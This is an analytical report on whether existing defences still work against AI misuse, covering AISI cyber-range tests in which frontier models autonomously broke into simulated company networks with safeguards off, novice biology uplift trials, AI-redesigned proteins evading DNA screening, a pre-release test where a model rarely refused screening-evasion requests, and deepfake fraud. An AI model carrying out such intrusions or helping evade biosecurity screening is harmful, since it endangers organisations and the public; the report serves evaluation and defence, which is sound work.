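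An earlier range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. Its designers built in a 32-step route from the starting point to the goal. No publicly released model had completed it before April 2026, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had done so. That model succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also succeeded in three of ten.

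People who trusted existing defences had a good answer to these results. They could argue that the model had followed a path somebody left open for it in a network that lacked basic security measures, and that a company with those measures in place would have no such path.

### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to be a much harder target. It represents the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI designed it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The builders worked through the likely threats, followed many recommended practices and did not deliberately leave a way in. The work took five months, and AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time.

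The institute then gave it to three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December:

| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in the computing equipment, unrelated to the test, ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that making a test and passing it are different jobs. Nobody has published a time for skilled human attackers on the same network.

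In AISI's tests, the two Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its ranges before. In the autumn's real attacks, by contrast, agents ran common tools against old weaknesses. The choice of models may explain much of the difference, since the attackers the FBI observed mostly used cheap models and AISI tested some of the best.

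The answer that worked for The Last Ones doesn't apply to Zero Energy, because its designers left no path open on purpose and took more care than most companies do. Both Astra models still got through, at a price that would stop few criminals. If a target is worth $20,000 to an attacker, $168 attempts pay for themselves when more than about one in 120 succeeds, although turning access into money has its own costs.

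Defences that are enough against one model may stop being enough within months, even if the organisation maintains them perfectly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and it did not get past the defences in the test. Its successors from later in the year got past the same defences. AISI cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar improvement in separate tests, some of them on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the challenges that Irregular rated easy, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model completed any of the most difficult "elite" challenges, so some targets were still beyond GPT-6 Astra, including on real systems.

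### The limits of the test

The test's most important limit is that no security team was defending the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that both the models and the network's automatic defences worked without human help.

The median of 15.4 hours in the table is about as long as an office is empty between 5:30 p.m. and 9 a.m. A company whose security staff work only office hours could miss an entire attack of that length, while one with staff on duty overnight would have many chances to stop it.

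A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no login details. In effect, they began as intruders who already had a foothold. The test therefore provides little evidence about measures that keep attackers out, such as exposing fewer systems to the internet. It provides more evidence about what happens after an employee opens a malicious attachment, which many organisations assume will happen eventually.

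AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same results from the released versions. OpenAI told reporters that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for riskier security work, and that it vets people who want broader access. AISI's result better indicates what an attacker could do with a stolen account approved for broader access, or with an equally capable unrestricted model. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027.

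The test range was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search, so it could have made the test either harder or easier than a real attack. The models also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. That is a fair description of the models' abilities, but they might still have succeeded less often against a network with defenders on duty.

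GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy network in all 12 runs. A model with a 78% chance of solving it on each attempt would do that only about 5% of the time, so Astra's true chance is probably higher than 78%. The runs show that the model is reliable against Zero Energy, but they don't show what share of well-defended companies it could get into, because all 12 were against the same network. It might be nearly all of them, or only those that share some weakness with this one. AISI would need to test the model on many different networks to find out.

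### How the NCSC read the result

In its statement of 1 December, the NCSC wrote that the results should not be taken as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could get into some British company networks, KBY Technologies reports. It was most worried about organisations that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It thought defenders could probably detect such attacks.

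The agency also said that any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date. In such assessments, organisations often accept a weakness because a skilled person would take too long to exploit it. If a model can do the same work overnight for a few hundred dollars, that reasoning fails even though the weakness hasn't changed.

None of the measures the NCSC then recommended was new. Its first priority is equipment connected to the internet. Organisations should disconnect anything that doesn't need to be reachable, and be able to monitor, isolate and recover the rest. Old systems that nobody can scan or patch should go offline, and until they do, their owners should assume that attackers may already be inside. For the rest of the network, the agency recommends tested backups, practice in responding to incidents, and passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret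 stored on the user's device.

Cyber Essentials has given organisations 14 days to install important security updates, but the NCSC now wants internet-facing systems patched within hours. Most British businesses had no policy of meeting even the 14-day deadline in 2025. An organisation could meet that deadline with a technician who spends a day on updates every other week. To patch within hours, it needs either automatic updates, which carry some risk that a faulty update stops the business, or someone who can test and install a fix at any time of day, and for many small organisations that would in effect be a new defence.

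Faster patching also does not protect against a flaw that an attacking model discovers itself, and Zero Energy makes that limit more important. Against such a flaw, an organisation depends on exposing fewer systems, limiting what an intruder can do with each one, and detecting the intrusion in time.

Most of the autumn's preventable attacks probably involved models weaker than the Astra pair. Against the strongest models, good preventive measures alone may no longer be enough, and defenders have to rely more on detection and response.

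### What would settle the matter

AISI has said that the next version of the range will test attacks from outside the network separately from those that begin with a foothold inside it, which will fix the setup error. The most useful experiment would run the same model against the same network with no security team, with one that works office hours, and with one on duty all the time. The testers could then measure how long each team takes to shut the intruder out, and how far the intruder gets first.

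Faster attacks would probably be much harder to stop. Suppose that in each hour of an attack, a team has a 10% chance of noticing the intruder and removing them. An attack that takes 15.4 hours then has about a 20% chance of finishing, while one that takes three hours, like the fastest the FBI described, has a 73% chance. Nobody yet has good figures for how quickly real teams catch AI agents, though the agents' noisy activity should make them easier to notice.

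Tests on a cyber range can't show how ordinary organisations are faring. Researchers would need to compare break-in rates between organisations with baseline security and those without it, but a simple comparison would mislead. Organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate probably have more money and better staff, and may suffer fewer break-ins for that reason alone. They may also report more break-ins because they have the monitoring to notice them. Researchers could reduce both problems by comparing organisations of the same size in the same industry, and by counting events that are difficult to miss, such as a shutdown or stolen records offered for sale.

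Tracking how the two rates change as AI-run attacks spread would be more informative than comparing them at a single point in time. If known measures still work, break-ins should rise steeply among organisations that lack them and hardly at all among the rest. If break-ins rise by a similar proportion in both groups, the measures still help but are no longer enough to keep the risk where it was. Japan's regulator could start now by asking the organisations behind its 830 reports which basic measures they had in place at the time of the break-in, and asking the same of similar organisations that reported nothing.

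## Do laboratory and supply barriers still stop biological attacks?

An AI agent can carry out most of a cyberattack from a computer, but a biological attack requires someone to obtain biological material and equipment, do delicate laboratory work and release the result. People who trust existing defences base much of their case on these physical steps, because even good advice from an AI doesn't remove them. Such advice might make the steps easier, though, and researchers have begun to measure by how much.

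### The barriers

The most obvious barrier is the difficulty of getting materials and equipment. Governments restrict who may hold the most dangerous pathogens, and many require background checks on laboratory staff. They can't restrict ordinary equipment nearly as tightly, because hospitals, universities and drug companies use it too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) notes that this overlap makes it difficult to tell harmful work from useful research.

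Laboratory work also takes skill that is hard to write down, which researchers call tacit knowledge. A protocol may require keeping cells healthy, but a beginner may not recognise unhealthy ones. An attacker who wants to build a pathogen from its genetic sequence also needs DNA, and many companies that sell it check orders. If an attack gets past these barriers, disease surveillance may detect the outbreak, and vaccines, drugs and isolation may limit it.

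Suppose an attacker has to make a workable plan, get the materials, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen, and has a 10% chance of succeeding at each step. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds one time in 10,000. An AI model that raises the chance of a workable plan to 90% makes success nine times as likely, but the attack still fails more than 99.9% of the time.

Real steps are not independent, because a trained virologist with a job in a suitable laboratory may get past most of them at once. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientifically trained members but failed to kill anyone when it released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them. Chan and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure uplift separately for lone novices, organised groups,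 insiders and states. Most of the evidence so far is about novices.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The largest laboratory trial ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

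Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them safety training and told them what to produce, but not how. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

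| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

People with AI did slightly worse on the main measure. They were 0.79 times as likely to finish (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few people succeeding, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

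After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

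### What the null result leaves open

The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it does little to rule out a smaller benefit.

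The trial provides even less evidence about later models. Participants mostly used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and several generations of models have appeared since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out trained people, who can ask better questions and notice bad answers.

In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack. Participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project, and the researchers simplified some of the work. But an attacker can take longer than the trial's eight weeks. The completion rates of 5% and 7% therefore aren't estimates of how often a real attempt would succeed.

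### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Some people took the trial as proof that tacit knowledge protects us. In an analysis published in November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND checked this claim against the participants' chat records and notebooks.

In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and join them in the laboratory. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces and 12 made the right product. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56), so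 poor hands-on skill explains fewer of the failures than the original count suggested.

The difference matters because a person can choose the pieces entirely on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

The 41% success rate may be too high an estimate for beginners in general, since the 29 people who chose correctly were probably more capable than the rest. Most of those 29 still failed. The reanalysis shows that bad advice kept beginners from doing some of what they could, but it does not show that good advice would have been enough.

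SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They think people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. Someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and can learn to follow a protocol and recognise common problems in weeks or months. Working out the cause of an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse don't need it.

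The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only about one person in 17 managed all three core tasks, despite having a free laboratory and unlimited attempts. Each basic skill may be easy enough to learn, but a beginner can still fail to combine several of them.

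### Tests of newer models

Later studies have used stronger models, but mostly for work on a computer or on paper. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI beat novices with only the internet on seven of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Chan and colleagues report that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate overall. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The novices often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they sometimes overruled good answers or asked poor questions.

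Amazon had non-experts write attack plans, some with its model and some with ordinary web search, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which was which. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) confirmed a material improvement for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. The AI developer Reflection ran a smaller trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a known virus, using either its new model or a competitor's. This comparison helps estimate the new model's marginal risk, since an attacker might use the competitor's model anyway. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the results were not statistically significant and that the study could not show whether any plan would work in a laboratory. The company says it is in the early stages of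 laboratory trials for more capable models.

Developers have meanwhile had to make decisions without that evidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. In its *System Card* (2026) for two models from September, Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The company does not think the model can replace the rare experts needed for a new one, though it is somewhat uncertain about this.

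The results seem to conflict mainly because they measure different things. AI can make a person much better at answering questions about biology but only slightly better at doing laboratory work. Working scientists have had a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

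Robots could narrow this gap by doing the laboratory work that a novice hasn't learned to do by hand. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a 2025 OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. Another system grew cells with results comparable to a person's. A novice would still need access to such a robot, so companies that rent out automated laboratories may become another good place to check customers and their orders.

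### How companies check DNA orders

Customers order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. Screening software compares it with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the match is close enough, a specialist reviews the order and the customer, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to want part of a virus and someone with no connection to any institution may not.

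Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point, because a design has to become a physical molecule before it can harm anyone. A check at this point works equally well whether the sequence came from a person, a textbook or an AI model. An attacker using an open-weight model without safeguards still has to order the DNA.

Screening DNA orders works only if someone has listed the dangerous sequence, the order resembles it, and the company runs the check. The threshold for a match also has to be right. Many harmless microbes share DNA with dangerous relatives, so software that flags every slight resemblance would overwhelm specialists with false alarms.

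AI could make screening software that relies on sequence resemblance less reliable. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and very different sequences can produce similar shapes. In a harmless example cited by Chan and colleagues, an AI system designed enzymes that worked about as well as natural ones while sharing as little as 31% of their sequence. A model might in principle redesign a toxin to keep its effect while changing the sequence that the software looks for.

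### A flaw and its repair

In a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues tested whether redesigned proteins could evade real screening software. They used freely available AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. The four screening tools they tested missed many of these variants.

The team kept the finding private while it worked with the makers of the tools to fix them. After the updates, the tools caught on average about 97% of the variants that the researchers thought most likely to still work. The researchers worked only on computers and did not make the proteins, so nobody can say how many of the 3% that got through would have been harmful.

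People who trust existing defences see this as how a defence should adapt. Friendly experts found a flaw before any known attacker used it, told the people who could fix it, and published after the repair. It took months, and nobody had to restrict the design tools. The remaining 3% also doesn't give an attacker unlimited attempts, because a blocked order can lead to an investigation that stops them from trying again.

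Other people think the study shows that screening by matching proteins against a list is becoming less sound. The repair made the software better at detecting altered versions of proteins on the list, but the software still can't detect a danger that resembles nothing on it. As design tools improve, the altered versions may also differ more from the originals. On this view, screening will eventually have to predict what a protein does, whether or not it resembles a listed one. Such predictions are still unreliable for many proteins, and developers would need good data about which functions are dangerous, which is sensitive information.

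Both readings fit the result because they concern different dangers. The repaired tools caught most disguised versions of known hazards, but the study did not test new designs that resemble nothing on the list. Chan and colleagues count both dangers as near-term concerns. Companies therefore have good reason to keep their lists while adding predictions of function, and to recognise that the next design tool may lower the 97% score.

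Models may also help people evade screening directly. In one set of tests described by Chan and colleagues, every AI agent outperformed the median expert at this task. Safeguards on the AI can therefore support screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused requests of this kind when its external classifiers were switched off, while versions with the full safeguards refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of these requests.

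### Who has to check

Screening software that catches 97% of disguised orders doesn't stop an attacker who finds one company that doesn't use it. The law on screening therefore probably matters more at present than the last few percentage points of accuracy.

In the United States, DNA screening began as voluntary. A new federal policy now covers scientists who receive federal money, but not other buyers, such as privately funded companies and hobbyists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, calls the system workable in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* It urges Congress to extend the system to everyone and says such a law has already been drafted.

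Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asks companies that sell DNA to check both orders and customers, but does not oblige them to. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 would make screening compulsory. Until the European Parliament and the member states agree on the act and its rules take effect, no EU-wide rule requires companies to screen.

Hopkins (2026) writes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that a US screening law has unusual political support, because both parties treat screening as a matter of national security and the industry is asking for rules. Companies that screen orders have to pay for software and specialists, and a law would stop competitors from undercutting them by not screening. Hopkins also thinks American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to screen to sell in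 the US.

That would leave out foreign companies with no American customers. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory are also a problem, because no outside company has to see the order. A law can require manufacturers to build a check into the machine and vet buyers, but somebody has to keep the check up to date. Hopkins recommends rules that can adapt as the technology changes and are linked to tests that the US standards agency NIST is developing. A law that only required companies to match orders against a fixed list would have become outdated when Wittmann and colleagues ran their experiment.

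### Whether attackers have a lasting advantage

Attackers may have a lasting advantage because they have to make a contagious pathogen only once and it then spreads on its own, while defenders have to protect people one at a time. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. Better AI could design a vaccine in an afternoon and still do little to speed up clinical trials or manufacturing.

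Controls on the AI are also weak here, because many of the relevant tools are specialised and open. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The developers of the genetic model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, but other researchers later trained it further on 110 such viruses and restored a modest ability to identify variants that evade immunity.

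Kapoor and Narayanan reply in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an attacker who has the information must still complete many other steps, and that defenders can strengthen protections at those steps now. They suggest better screening and tracking of materials, and using AI to judge how risky new compounds are. Their argument doesn't depend on developing vaccines faster than a virus spreads, because an attack is easiest to stop before the virus has been made.

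Early detection would help too. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks sooner is about 25 times smaller. This kind of surveillance can work against pathogens nobody anticipated, and so can masks and clean indoor air. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring, and makes recommendations on screening, detection, response and recovery. As the title suggests, resilience can also deter attacks, because people have less reason to attempt one they expect to fail.

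COVID-19 showed how much damage a virus can do before defences catch up, but also that the known defences work, since vaccines saved millions of lives. Governments had pandemic plans, but many carried them out late or badly. Failure to apply working defences is therefore as big a problem in biology as in computer security, and an epidemic does far more harm before the mistake can be corrected.

The dispute also depends on whether AI will produce pathogens worse than any in nature. Researchers have used genetic models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), who has a background in such viruses, argues that the designs were not really new because the researchers had tuned the model on many close relatives of the virus they wanted. The writer compares this to reciting a memorised poem with a few words changed.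 Chan and colleagues know of no published, experimentally confirmed case of AI designing a new human pathogen. A harmful one would need to combine several difficult traits, such as spreading well between people and escaping their immunity.

Known pathogens are therefore the more immediate concern, and the existing barriers still give considerable protection against them. These barriers seem to work best against an isolated beginner. They work less well against someone with some training, who already has much of the skill that beginners lack and might get help from AI with the rest. An attacker's advantage would last only if governments failed to make screening universal and detection fast, or if AI and robots removed the need for skill before governments had done so.

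### Experiments that could narrow the dispute

The most useful next step would be to repeat the 2025 trial with current models and more people. If 6.6% of beginners succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as in the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The first trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, the larger trial would cost about $8 million, which companies and governments making decisions about such models could afford.

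A new trial should also include people with a year or two of biology training, with and without AI. If AI helped them little, the case for relying on laboratory barriers would be much stronger. If most of them could complete the whole sequence with AI but not without it, defence would have to rely far more on screening and control of materials, and there would be a stronger case for restricting the models.

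Screening of DNA orders needs a different kind of test, in which authorised testers order harmless sequences that the software should flag, without warning the companies, and publish the share that got through. Repeating the test every year with the newest design tools would show whether software fixes keep up with sequences redesigned to evade screening. It would also show how many companies don't screen orders at all, which better software can't fix.

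## Do defences that recognise people and known content still work?

Software that checks DNA orders against a list can miss a sequence that resembles nothing on it. Several defences against abuse, fraud and deception share this weakness because they also depend on recognising something. AI weakens three of them, though not equally: websites blocking images that investigators have seen before, accountants relying on a manager's familiar voice when they follow instructions, and voters judging whether a video shows a real event.

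### Matching images of child sexual abuse

Online services look for known images of child sexual abuse by comparing digital fingerprints called hashes. A hash is a short string of digits that software calculates from an image. In a simplified example from Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), the software turns a picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into 25 squares. Each square gets a 1 or a 0, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average, so the hash is 25 digits long.

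The service then counts how many digits differ between the new hash and each hash on its list. If somebody resizes the picture or edits it slightly, most squares stay on the same side of the average and only a few digits change. A service that treated a difference of up to two digits as a match would still catch the copy. But a different photograph of the same person would usually produce quite different digits, because the method compares whole images and doesn't identify what they show.

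Somebody has to find an image before its hash can go on a list. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that gets abuse images taken down, people assess each one. The IWF's *All-time hash data* records 3,224,085 hashes by the end of 2025, including 317,101 added that year. British rules now require online services to use hash matching.

Hash matching misses a newly generated image because its hash isn't on file. This gap existed before AI, since matching also misses a photograph that an abuser has just taken. British border officers can scan a phone in about 15 seconds for files in a police database. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law behind these searches, notes that the scan finds nothing outside the database. AI makes the gap much larger because an offender can produce any number of new images without access to a child.

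Hash matching still works against copies of known images. The Internet Watch Foundation adds realistic AI-generated images of child sexual abuse to its hash list once it finds them. A single hash can then block an image wherever services check the list, even if 1,000 people are sharing it, but it doesn't block the other 999 images if each person makes a different one. Matching therefore becomes less useful the more offenders make their own images instead of trading them.

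In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. According to its *Harm without limits* (2026), 3,443 of these were videos, up from 13 the year before, and 65% of the videos were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, nearly 40% more than in all of 2025. These counts depend partly on where analysts look, but a change in where they look is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 videos to more than 3,000. AI material is still a small share of what they find.

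Many of the generated images depict real children, including survivors whose abuse ended years ago. British children can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have come from ordinary editing software.

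### What AI images do to investigators

Police look through abuse images for children they can still rescue. The IWF warns that generated images make this work harder, because investigators may spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist or dismiss a real child as synthetic. Its analysts can sometimes tell that an image is fake only because they know the victim and know that the event never happened. Defendants can also claim that genuine evidence came from AI.

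In the United States, little of the sorting happens before reports reach investigators. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives companies' reports of suspected abuse, received more than 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025. Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of them, none of which contained information anyone could act on, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). The rest included more than 7,000 reports about users who had generated or possessed AI abuse images, and more than 30,000 about users who had tried to make them by uploading a picture with written instructions. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much material offenders are making.

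NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. The companies that submitted files marked only about 11,000 as AI-generated in the same period.

### Classifiers, laws and lawful testing

Classifiers can fill part of the gap that matching leaves. A classifier trained on abuse images can flag a new photograph or a generated picture without a matching hash, but it makes more mistakes than hash matching does. Suppose a service receives 10 million images a day and its classifier wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. Staff would have to review about 10,000 innocent pictures a day, many of them private family photographs.

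Governments have also begun to act against the tools that generate abuse images. Britain already banned making or possessing AI abuse images, but not possessing a model adapted to produce them. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply such a model, with a maximum sentence of five years. It targets people who adapt models for this purpose and exempts ordinary AI developers. In the EU, a ban on certain AI systems that generate or manipulate abuse material took effect on 2 December, according to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026). The IWF found in March that the United States had no federal law explicitly against the generators, though 45 states had banned the images.

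British law had also hindered prevention, because a developer that tested whether its model could produce abuse images risked committing a crime if the test produced any. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) describes the change that lets authorised testers check models and their safeguards, and the 2026 act allows ministers to approve organisations for this work.

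Testing should help most with models that companies run themselves, because the company can fix a weakness for every user at once. It helps less with open-weight models that offenders have already downloaded and altered. The law can punish people caught with these models, but the police have to find them first, and a hash-matching service can't check images that someone makes on a private computer and never shares.

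Authorised testers could measure how well services' classifiers work by running them on innocent images and on abuse images that no list contains, both photographed and AI-generated, and recording how many of each they flag. Hotlines could also publish the share of AI images found each year that had already circulated elsewhere. If most had, matching would still detect many of them, but if nearly all were new, services would have to rely mainly on classifiers and on safeguards in the AI models.

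### The Arup video call

People who control money have often treated a familiar voice or face as proof of identity. In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It mentioned a confidential transaction, and the employee suspected phishing.

The employee then joined a video call that appeared to include the chief financial officer and several colleagues. They looked and sounded right, so the employee stopped worrying. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake, and the criminals had prepared the video in advance from existing recordings. The employee transferred HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transactions, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

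The employee was right to doubt the message, but a video call overcame that doubt. The check that eventually exposed the fraud required nothing more advanced than a telephone, and would probably have prevented the fraud if the employee had done it before the first transfer.

It is hard to say how much money criminals take using cloned voices. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Puri, a researcher at RAND, cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion for American losses in 2023 from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. Puri says the FBI named generative AI as a key driver, but the total includes scams that used only email, so it does not measure losses to cloned voices. Puri also cites a survey by the security company McAfee in which 25% of American adults had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. One victim can have dozens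 of acquaintances, so the share of actual victims must be lower. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that such harms were well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they were remained limited.

### How well people and machines spot fakes

In two studies that Puri cites, from 2023 and 2024, people detected only about 60% of generated faces and a similar share of synthetic speech samples. Guessing would give about 50%. The studies used fairly small, old generators, so people may do worse against current ones. An accountant at work also has less reason to look for fakes than a participant in a study about them.

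Deepfake detection software does better in the laboratory than in ordinary use. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Their scores were 50% lower for video and 48% lower for audio than on earlier test sets. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts.

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose one call in 10,000 to a company's finance staff uses a cloned voice, and a detector catches 95% of fakes while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine calls. Out of 10,000 calls, it would flag about 100 genuine ones and, most likely, the one fake. Staff who learned that about 99% of warnings were false would probably start to ignore them. The detector would be more useful on the small number of calls that ask for a large payment,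 where a false alarm causes only a short delay.

### Calling back, and voices as passwords

Calling back works because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a fake. An employee who gets an unusual request in a call that seems to be from their manager hangs up and rings the manager on a number from the company directory. This reaches the real manager even if a criminal has copied the manager's voice perfectly. The check fails if the employee uses a number from the suspicious message, or if the criminal has taken over the manager's phone number.

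Two-person approval works for a similar reason, as long as the two people check separately. Like any extra layer of defence, the second check adds little if it fails for the same reason as the first, and two people who join the same fake video call may well make the same mistake.

Asking a caller a private question can also help. In 2024 a caller who sounded like Benedetto Vigna, the chief executive of Ferrari, contacted one of the carmaker's executives about a confidential deal. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Families can agree on a code word, but they have to remember to ask for it when a caller sounds like a frightened relative.

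A person's voice is no longer a safe password. Some banks have let customers into their accounts after software matched their speech to a stored recording. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used an AI copy of his own voice to get past this check at Lloyds Bank. The check relied on voices being hard to imitate, since anyone who has posted a video of themselves speaking has already given out a sample. AI has made voices easy to imitate, and customers can't change their voice after someone copies it. Banks can replace the check with a passkey.

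Upstream controls offer little help here. Puri simulated the computing needed for past fraud and disinformation campaigns and found that consumer equipment could handle most of it. Ten older graphics processors, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough for every campaign in the study. Puri notes that it is not fully proven that models small enough to run on this equipment would do the job well, but they have been improving quickly.

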